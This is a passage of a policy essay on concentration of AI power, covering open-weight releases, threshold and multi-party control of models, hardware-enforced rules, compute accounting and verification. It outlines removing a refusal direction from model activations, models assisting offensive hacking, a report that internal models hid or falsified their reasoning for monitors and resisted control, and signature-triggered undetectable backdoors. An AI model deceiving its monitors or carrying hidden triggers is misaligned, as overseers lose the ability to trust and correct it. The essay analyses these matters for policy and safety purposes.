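Those refusals are easy to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. They averaged each model's activations (its internal numbers) on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction linked to refusing. When they removed that direction, the models largely stopped refusing and kept most of their other abilities. The method needs no retraining, but a small amount of retraining can have a similar effect.

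With Kimi K3, attackers would not need the method. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes tested the model together, it helped with exploits and offensive hacking without objecting, although it was much less capable than the leading American models. CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. But a less capable model can still do harm. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published those fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

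Supporters of publication reply that defenders need the same tools. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta, takes this position. It concedes that a developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in the same article that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

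Both sides of the debate over open models have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open models, and that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture. Two days later, OpenAI was among the signatories of the industry letter. The chip makers and cloud companies that also signed earn money when customers run open models. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was making this case in December, partly because open models lower costs.

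The defenders' argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can fix a flaw in its program within days, and a model that finds the flaw can help write the fix. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The industry letter takes its examples of defence from cybersecurity and does not address this concern.

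### Restricting the most dangerous capabilities

Amodei says that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the government to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. In August the White House chose to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall.

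Someone must also act when a model fails a test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning models that fail. It quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies, while bad actors abroad would download the file anyway. The article compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. A file is much easier to smuggle than a gun, but the twenty accelerators that K3 needs are not. A ban on hosting would make a very large model harder to misuse, though it would do little about a small one. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to work.

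Developers can also try to leave dangerous skills out of a model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the published version solved 81 per cent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it still solved far more than K3, which solved 33.3 per cent. General improvements in coding probably outweighed the effect of the cuts. Filtering might work better for biology, where an attacker may need specific facts that a general-purpose model can do without.

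A narrow restriction of this kind is compatible with preventing capture if the rules are public and apply equally to every developer. It would still leave those capabilities with the few organisations that already have them, so somebody would have to oversee how those organisations use them.

### Barak on monopoly and Konwinski on a research commons

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who works on AI safety, objects to leaving that power with any single party. In *All Watched Over*, he observes that AI gets more capable as it uses more computing power, data and electricity, and that few parties can afford such systems. Those few might keep all the economic value, and people may be tempted to hand increasing control to the AI. He thinks concentration of power could be the default path, though not inevitable, and concludes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence."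 He applies this to well-behaved AI too, because a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process.

Barak grants that the risks are real. But he points out that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the US National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, and people later judged that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. He wants safeguards, and evidence about both the risks and whether the safeguards work. The historical comparison is a good reason to distrust open-ended emergency powers. It is a weaker argument against a published test for one dangerous capability, and neither example involved a weapon that could start a pandemic. Barak does not call for publishing every model, and several competing closed developers, each under strong checks, could also satisfy his principle.

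Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, begins a more specific proposal with a 2026 episode in which Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision. The policy would not have affected someone running published weights on their own machines.

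He does not think publication is enough, though, and rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons that would give leading scientists the computing power, models and staff to work near the frontier without joining a private company. Public money, philanthropy and willing companies would pay for it. He cites the internet as a precedent, where Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others kept the basic protocols open and industries built on them.

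The precedent is imperfect, because anyone can implement an internet protocol cheaply, whereas Konwinski estimates that a new frontier model costs billions. But the commons would address two weaknesses of relying on published weights: chips are scarce outside a few companies, and commercial developers have to keep publishing. Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, and hopes that having less would lead its researchers to ideas those laboratories overlook. The commons would need rules about who may use its computers and which models it publishes, and whoever set those rules would hold some of the power he wants to spread.

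## Dividing control of a model among several parties

Shared control falls between publishing a model's weights and leaving them with the developer. Several parties jointly hold the model, and none can run or change it alone. Unlike open access, shared control doesn't guarantee that any particular person can use the model. A hospital, for example, would need a group's approval instead of one company's, and the group could refuse.

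The basic tool is a threshold scheme, which divides a secret or a power among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. For example, five universities could share control of a model so that any three can authorise its use. They could also share control over changes to the model if the machines that run it accept a new version only when three of the five have signed it.

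### Sharing a secret among three holders

Adi Shamir published the best-known threshold scheme in 1979. Suppose a dealer wants to share the number 5 so that any two of three holders can recover it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, to form the line 5 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it. The line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14, so the shares are the remainders 8, 0 and 3.

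Any two points determine the line. The holders of 8 and 0 can work out that the value changes by −8 in one step, which is the same as 3 in remainders after division by 11, so going back one step from 8 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Someone who has only the 8 knows that the secret and the slope add up to 8, but every secret from 0 to 10 fits some slope, so no amount of computing power would reveal the right one. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line.

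A dealer could share every weight of a model this way, but each share would be as large as the model, or 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3. It is simpler to encrypt the weights and share only the key, which takes 32 bytes.

Someone must combine the shares to run the model, and that party then holds the whole model and can keep a copy, so the threshold protects the model only until its first use. The developer poses a similar problem, because it had the complete weights before dividing them and cannot prove that it deleted every copy. Shared control therefore constrains the developer only if the weights never existed anywhere it could read them.

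### Computing without combining the shares

Secure multi-party computation lets the holders run a program on their shares without combining them. Suppose they also share the number 2, using the line 2 + x, so the new shares are 3, 4 and 5. To add the two secrets, each holder adds their two shares, which gives 0, 4 and 8. Those points lie on the line 7 + 4x, whose constant term, 7, is the correct sum.

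Multiplication is harder. If each holder multiplies their two shares, the results are 2, 0 and 4, which lie on a parabola that hides the product, 10. Recovering it takes three holders instead of two, and would take four after multiplying by another shared number. The holders therefore have to exchange messages after each multiplication to get new shares that lie on a line. A language model needs billions of multiplications, which the holders can process in batches. It also needs functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and takes several rounds of messages each time.

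*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running models on shared or encrypted data. Excluding systems that activate only part of the model or encrypt only part of the data, the largest model any of them ran had 13 billion parameters. That record dates from 2024, and Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters.

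These systems are far slower than an ordinary service. PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Zhou and colleagues. Das and colleagues put the time for each token after the first at 164 seconds. A faster system, *FuseFSS* (2026), took 10.6 seconds to run Llama 3.1 8B once over 64 tokens. Before that, it took 6.6 seconds to generate 160 gigabytes of random key material, and each new run needs fresh keys.

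Das and colleagues extrapolated from published results that the fastest method would take about 115 seconds per token on a 70-billion-parameter model, and PUMA about 27 minutes. One ordinary server runs a model of that size at tens of milliseconds per token. A 300-token answer would take more than nine hours with the fastest method and over five days with PUMA. These figures are uncertain, but even a tenfold error would leave both methods far too slow for a chat service.

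Holders in different countries are harder for one government to control, but their messages take longer to arrive. For BERT-base, a small language model, *FuseFSS* took 1.1 seconds in the laboratory and would take a projected 9.9 seconds over a link with a 4-millisecond delay. The delay between London and New York is many times longer. Adding holders also slows responses. In tests that excluded network delays, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the response time from under a second to several seconds.

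Most of these systems also assume that every party follows the rules and does not pool information with the others. This assumption is reasonable for hospitals protecting patients' data, but less so for rivals guarding a powerful model. *FuseFSS* also relies on a dealer that supplies random numbers to mask the data. If the dealer gave those numbers to either server, that server could remove the masks.

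### Protected hardware and split layers

The holders can instead combine their shares only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which adds much less overhead. Each holder checks the machine's attestation, then encrypts its share of the key so that only the approved program can read it. The program combines the shares, decrypts the weights and runs the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the TEE added less than 7 per cent overhead, close to what Cai and colleagues measured on a busy accelerator.

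This is the only one of these methods that could serve a large model at commercial speed today. But it weakens the guarantee that three of five holders must agree, because a host that defeated the TEE, with the chip maker's help or by a physical attack, could extract the weights without any holder's consent. The holders also lose control once they release the key, unless the program needs a new one every day.

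Another approach divides the model by layers, the successive stages of its computation. One member might hold layers 1 to 20 and pass the results to the member with layers 21 to 40, and so on, so no member has the whole model. Petals, an open project that began in 2022, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM across volunteers' machines at about one token per second. It later reached up to six tokens per second with Llama 2 70B. Petals showed that splitting a model by layers is practical, but it did not test whether this keeps the model secret, because the weights of both models were already public.

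Each member can read its own layers, so the members can pool them to assemble the model. They also see the intermediate results of users' requests, and Das and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct the original text from such data. A layer-split network stops if any layer is missing, whereas a threshold scheme tolerates absent holders. Giving copies of each layer to several members prevents these stoppages, but it also means more combinations of members could assemble the model.

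### Who controls decentralised training

If many parties trained a model together, in principle no single developer would have the finished weights to begin with. Several groups have trained models over the internet on machines in many places. The table gives estimates of the computation in each run, based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and includes a conventional run by Meta for comparison.

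| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta only |

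*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three internet runs. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps and then shared its changes with the others. Sending all 72 billion changes at 32 bits each would have taken 288 gigabytes. The software kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which reduced the update to about 2 gigabytes.

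Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on the MMLU exam, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. Strangers can therefore train a competent model over ordinary internet connections. But Meta's 2024 run used about 80 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of current frontier models, would use about 210 times as much.

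The run did not create shared control, because every participant had the whole model and Covenant AI published the weights. The run also had some central direction. In each round, a program called a validator scored contributions by how much they improved the model and decided which ones counted. The organisers chose the training data and extended the schedule when too few participants took part. Joining required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, which excluded nearly all individuals.

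Prime Intellect's later models relied more on central machines. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), outside computers generated practice answers while trusted central machines updated the weights. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger model with 106 billion parameters, which the company built from a model Z.ai had already trained, using a single cluster of 512 accelerators.

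Pluralis, another company in this field, comes closest to shared control. It splits a model's layers among participants during training, so that none of them ever has a full set of weights. In 2025 its researchers reported compressing the traffic between layers about a hundredfold, which let them train billion-parameter models over connections of 80 megabits per second. If this worked for frontier models, the developer would no longer be left with a full copy, but the models trained this way so far are much smaller.

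### Open, monetizable and loyal models

*OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, proposes a model file that anyone can download and run on their own machine but that works well only on inputs the owner has approved. The owner could then charge for each request and refuse harmful ones. The name stands for "open, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means loyal to the owner. The basic design therefore lets many people hold the model but leaves control of it with the owner.

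Nobody has built such a file for a large model. An ordinary permission check would not work because anyone with the file can delete the check. Proposed remedies include scrambling the program so that the check is hard to find, running it in a TEE, and encrypting the weights so that only the owner can decrypt the answers. According to Cheng's 2025 talk *OML*, computing on encrypted weights takes around a thousand times the resources of ordinary computing. Cheng also rules out TEEs for large models, saying that no accelerator on sale supports them, but Nvidia's H100 already did at the time.

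The working version, OML 1.0, only detects unauthorised use afterwards. Before giving a host a copy of the model, the owner trains that copy to give a specific, unlikely response to each of many secret phrases. These pairs of phrases and responses are called fingerprints, and each host's copy has its own set. The host leaves a deposit and promises to report every request it serves. Testers posing as customers then send some of the secret phrases. If they get the expected responses and the host has not reported those requests, it loses its deposit. Researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without measurably harming its performance.

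This protects the owner's income much better than it controls how people use the model. Testers never encounter a host that uses the model privately, and the owner cannot take the file back. Hosts can also compare their copies to find and remove the fingerprints. More fundamentally, Cheng adds that someone with the file and unlimited approved requests could eventually reconstruct what the model does.

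Cheng suggests a future design in which OML could support shared control, if the essential step of approving a request were small enough for several parties to compute together. Cheng also proposes using OML only to settle disputes. A provider would sell access through an API as usual but also publish an OML version of the model. A customer who suspected the provider of substituting a different model could run the published version and compare the answers. This use looks more practical because it wouldn't need fast hardware or a new payment system, though it still requires a working OML file.

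### Chips that enforce shared rules

Rules can also be built into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks everything that enters and leaves. If someone opens the case, the device erases its keys and can also destroy the AI chip. The design would be public so that rival states could inspect it.

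The guarantee processor could simply report what the AI chip has done, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. It could also enforce rules, such as allowing a model to run only on approved chips with its safety filters attached. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states that would have to sign each update. A chip might stop working unless it installed an update every three months, so its owner could not avoid new rules by skipping updates.

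The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that such hardware would reduce the need to choose between giving many people access to powerful AI and restricting it tightly. It reasons that a country could export chips and models widely if the chips prevented theft and the removal of safeguards. It proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. The institute's essay shares an author with the report by Petrie and colleagues, so it is not independent support for the idea.

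The argument is convincing for rules that a chip can check, such as limits on its location or a requirement to run a filter. It is weaker for misuse that depends on a person's intentions. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or exploit it. Someone would still have to decide who gets access to such capabilities.

The states that make chips could also leave the agreement by making ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would hold if a defector had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning were worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. As a rough check, if defeat and catastrophe count as zero, a defector at those limits can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as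 the 1 it gets by staying in. With the same odds, a state that valued winning at three times the existing balance could expect about 2 and would leave.

### Collusion, concentrated votes and legal orders

Any group of holders large enough to run a shared model can also steal it. Requiring more holders to cooperate (a higher threshold) makes collusion harder but also makes it easier for a few holders to block the model's use. The table assumes five holders, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being absent, independently of the others.

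| Holders needed to run the model | Chance that enough are corrupt to take it | Chance that enough are absent to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to cooperate looks like a good compromise, but the figures depend on the holders being independent. If one investor, employer or government can direct three of them, the chance of capture equals the chance that this party wants the model.

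Holders can limit the risk of someone stealing shares one at a time by refreshing them. In the example with the secret 5, they could add a random line whose secret is 0, such as 0 + 4x, which changes the shares from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4. A thief who took the first holder's old 8 and later the second holder's new 8 would calculate a secret of 8 instead of 5. Refreshing doesn't help if two holders keep their old shares and combine them.

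Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated Covenant-72B, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the parties sharing control are independent of each other. Three people hold the keys for approving changes to the network. In April 2026 Covenant AI left, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the arrangement "decentralization theatre". Unchained reported Dare's allegations that the co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the three-person group, made changes alone and cut off the payments that funded Covenant's work. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denied being able to suspend those payments. The public record doesn't settle who was right, and knowing that three people hold keys doesn't show whether one of them controls the others.

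Networks that let people vote in proportion to their tokens have a related weakness, because anyone with enough money can buy control. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that using a blockchain "does not guarantee decentralization". *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network for auditing AI systems that guarantees correct decisions only while dishonest participants make up no more than 30 per cent. Even with a thousand members, that guarantee would no longer hold if one dishonest fund had 31 per cent of the votes.

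Computing power can concentrate in the same way. If a network splits a model into ten parts and gives each new machine one part at random, a party that keeps adding machines under different names needs only about 29 on average to collect all ten. An open network therefore can't stop a moderately rich participant from collecting the whole model unless it checks who its members are, and whoever does the checking gains a new power.

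Governments can compel even honest holders. If any three of five holders can run a model and three are in the United States, the US government could order those three to hand over their shares or to refuse service to foreigners, as it did with Fable 5. With two holders in the United States, two in France and one in Japan, no single government could take the model or block it through the holders alone. But a government can still seize or switch off the machines that run the model if they are in its country. Spreading the machines across countries avoids this only if the method tolerates the delay in communication between them or if each host runs a complete copy.

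### Stopping a shared model quickly

Suppose a shared model turns out to help people make biological weapons, and the holders disagree about what to do. If stopping the model takes three signatures, it keeps running until three holders sign. A rule that requires three new signatures every day to keep the model running would stop it within a day unless three holders want to continue. The second rule is safer, but users could lose access whenever the holders disagree.

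A group could also let any single holder pause the model for, say, 48 hours. This would allow a quick response in an emergency, but five holders pausing in turn could keep a hospital's model offline for ten days. A hostile government could also interrupt the model by controlling just one holder. Limiting each holder to one pause a year would reduce abuse, but a holder might then have no pause left in a real emergency.

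There may be no effective way to stop some shared models. In 2024 Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, described a "no-off problem" in which no single party can halt a model that a large network trained and runs together. Long argued that open governance would still make such networks safer than today's private laboratories. That might hold for slow harms, which leave time for a vote, but not for an attack that takes hours.

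Hardware-enforced rules make a stop possible, but three months between compulsory updates is far too long in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues would let the rule-makers shorten the interval, but the rule-makers would have to agree to this before the crisis. A short interval also conflicts with another use that Petrie and colleagues propose, in which a leading state gives a rival "irrevocable" access to its model on sealed chips. If those chips need regular updates, whoever signs the updates can end that access by refusing to sign.

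## What outsiders cannot verify about a provider

Access tokens, published weights and shared keys apply only to models that a developer has agreed to share. The developer could honour every agreement, prove that each public answer came from the promised model, and still keep a stronger model for itself.

### Why valid proofs can hide a stronger model

Suppose two companies sell access to model A. Each has published a cryptographic commitment to A's weights and attaches a valid proof to every answer. The first company has no other model, but the second also has model B, which is far stronger and which only its executives use, on machines that never handle customer requests. Customers of the two companies could receive exactly the same answers, commitments and proofs. Any check of this material would then give the same result for both companies, so it could not reveal model B, however good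 the cryptography.

The second company could easily prove that it has a stronger model, for example by using B to answer a question that A cannot, but the first company has no comparable way to prove that it has no other model. A zero-knowledge proof covers only data that the prover has committed to, and a company hiding a model never commits to it, just as an exchange's private loan never enters its proof of reserves. To prove that it has disclosed everything, a company needs evidence about something it cannot leave out.

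Parity is even harder to verify, because people can use the same weights and have very different capabilities. For example, a commitment to the weights could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which share their weights but not their safeguards. A guarantee of parity would also have to cover filters, hidden instructions, tools and computing power. An executive who can run a thousand copies for a week gets 168,000 times as many hours of the model's work as a legislator who can run one copy for an hour.

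Attested software could apply the same limits to everyone who uses a service, but customers still could not verify that it was the only service available to the provider's employees.

### The gap between internal and public models

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

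The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements of the gap, but some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with a research version of Claude that customers cannot use. OpenAI proved hundreds of other results with help from a model it has not released. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, so these results establish a minimum for what the private systems can do. They do not show how much more the systems can do. The companies chose what to publish, and a company trying to conceal a capability would publish nothing.

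OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that had drawbacks. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Mills quotes neither spokesperson disputing that the gap exists.

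A gap between the models companies use internally and those they release is not yet capture while two companies compete and release their models within months, but a permanent policy of internal use would be more worrying. Mills reports that some people want frontier models to stay inside the leading companies, which would give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would then decide which uses of their strongest models to offer customers.

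There are also signs that AI companies are becoming the main users of their own models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces part of an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that cites a leaked investor letter. By the letter's estimates, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and training, experiments and internal use take more than 70 per cent of the company's computing power. Customers cannot check these estimates.

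### A public release before each successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. One of his ideas is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one.

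In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2 December 2026) proposed an amendment requiring a model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Patel argues that this would let developers learn from problems in public use, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, reduce racing, and prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company.

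Patel expects the gap to widen without such a rule. Like Forethought, Patel argues that the same delay matters more as progress speeds up. Patel adds that the delay may also grow, because a public release requires safeguards, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and training for tasks that AI research does not need, such as designing slides. Releases that threaten jobs could also provoke the public or the government, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less to gain from selling its current model. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that companies can pay for their chips without much revenue from customers.

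One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. A determined user could keep rewording a request until the model helped with a biological weapon, and the monitoring software might miss it. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards should not let the model build its successor either, because monitors that miss a model helping someone make a weapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. Patel would give companies time to add safeguards before release, and says the problems they must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those they must solve to use it safely for AI research.

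This reply is strong when the danger comes from the model's own aims. It is weaker when the danger comes from users, because a model that obeys everyone may be safe with a hundred vetted researchers but not with a hundred million strangers. If the safeguards fail once in a million malicious requests, 10,000 people who each make a thousand such requests will succeed about ten times. Public release creates a risk that careful internal use may avoid, and in biology even one success could be catastrophic.

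AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, doubts that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. His doubt seems justified, because answering the public's questions well doesn't show how thousands of copies of a model would behave while redesigning their own training.

The proposal would still limit how far a company could get ahead in secret, because the company would have to make each model public before using it to build another. But it would not create parity. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, to stop foreign rivals from using it during the waiting period. In Patel's example, a company could use Mythos for internal research if Fable was available to the public. The company would then keep exclusive use of the ability that matters most for extending its lead.

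Inspectors could check parts of such a rule with existing tools. If a company published a commitment to a model's weights on 1 March, inspectors could verify the date and use attestation to confirm that the public service and the company's research software both used those weights. They would also need a definition of public release, because a company could claim to have released the model while charging a price nobody would pay or limiting each customer to a few requests a day.

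The rule must also define "model," because developers keep training a model after its first version. If every small update restarted the 90 days, research would nearly stop, but if no update did, a company could improve the "same" model for a year. The rule must also say whether a model counts as helping to build its successor when it grades the successor's answers or only suggests an experiment.

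The hardest thing to show is that a company used only its public model for research. It could put that model in its official research tools and use a secret one on another cluster. To rule that out, inspectors would have to know what the company was running on every cluster.

### Accounting for all the computing power

A company can leave a model off a list, but it needs chips to train or run a large one. A few firms make those chips, and inspectors can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that a developer or state has accurately described its declared uses of computing power, and that it has no large undeclared uses, whether through unexplained activity in known data centres or on chips hidden elsewhere.

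Verification starts with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a more technical method, each chip replies to servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Paris within one millisecond of being contacted must be within 150 kilometres of it. The chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it, but someone who extracted that key could send a valid reply from another machine.

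Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Training can now be spread over many sites without any of them necessarily looking unusual, whereas advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors must still account for smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began.

Inspectors then have to establish what each chip was doing. The operator keeps a register of every job, with the chips it used and its start and end times. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to check the register:

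- Security features in the chips could record their activity and attest to it.
- Devices on the network cables could compare the data passing between chips with the declared job.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how hard the chips were working.
- Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results.

Finally, inspectors subtract the chip-hours they have verified from the total available. If the remainder is too small to train a model of a given size, they can conclude that nobody secretly trained one on these chips, even without knowing how the unverified chip-hours were used.

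Another approach makes some groups of chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would need to send only 400 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending one uncompressed update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take nearly six days. But Covenant-72B's software compressed its updates to about 2 gigabytes, which would take less than an hour and a half to send. Inspectors would need to tighten the limits on outside connections as compression improved.

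### How much computing power could stay hidden

Suppose a company has a million accelerators and inspectors verify what 95 per cent of them did. Each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company makes use of 40 per cent of that capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the remaining 50,000 could perform:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about four times the computation that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A provider could therefore use the unexplained 5 per cent to train a large model in secret within a quarter.

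Inspectors would have to account for about 96.8 per cent of the chips to keep the unaccounted-for chips below 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 99.7 per cent to keep them below 10²⁵. A company could also train more slowly. Over a full year, the same 50,000 accelerators could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A company can also hide work on chips that inspectors have located. Suppose it says its declared jobs used 36 per cent of the chips' capacity when its software actually reached 40 per cent. The jobs would then have taken a tenth less time than the register shows. Across 950,000 declared accelerators, the company could use the spare time to do the work of 95,000 chips, nearly twice the unexplained 50,000. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a job could run as an open problem in the field.

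Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training computation become weaker as training methods improve. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ carry systemic risk. If training became three times as efficient each year (an assumed rate), a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. That is far below the US threshold but still above the EU one, though enforcing the EU threshold against hidden training would require much more precise accounting.

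Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models are above a threshold, because the company holds the records of how it trained them. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid some of these problems, but inspectors would first have to know the model existed.

Computing power remains worth tracking even if each training run needs less of it, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for running the finished model. Suppose the secret model used 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and ran at 10 per cent of the chips' capacity. The 50,000 unexplained accelerators could then produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 250,000 copies working at 100 tokens a second each. An account that covered only training runs would miss this use, even if the copies gave one party a research workforce that nobody else had.

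Much of the equipment for such accounting is not ready. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in the accounting, but that methods using chips and sensors can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of their mechanisms need years of development, although physical access can often replace missing technology. Both reports are mainly about rival states. A domestic regulator could check a private company more easily, because it could enter the buildings, obtain sales records and question staff under oath. But the regulator would offer no protection if its own government ran the secret project.

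Such accounting also raises the recursive oversight problem, because the agency doing it would learn a great deal about every developer. Baker and colleagues suggest methods that keep the details confidential and rules that require several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Backdoors in a verified model

A model can also serve someone else's interests even when everyone knows it exists and can verify its weights. The weights could already contain a secret loyalty, one of Forethought's risk factors for a coup, when the developer commits to them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that such behaviour can be infeasible to find. The paper describes two ways to hide a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger.

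Their first construction hides a backdoor from anyone who can only send the model questions. A dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature to an ordinary model. If one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives an answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who found an input that set off the backdoor would in effect have forged a signature. Someone who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a trigger if the signature scheme had 128-bit security.

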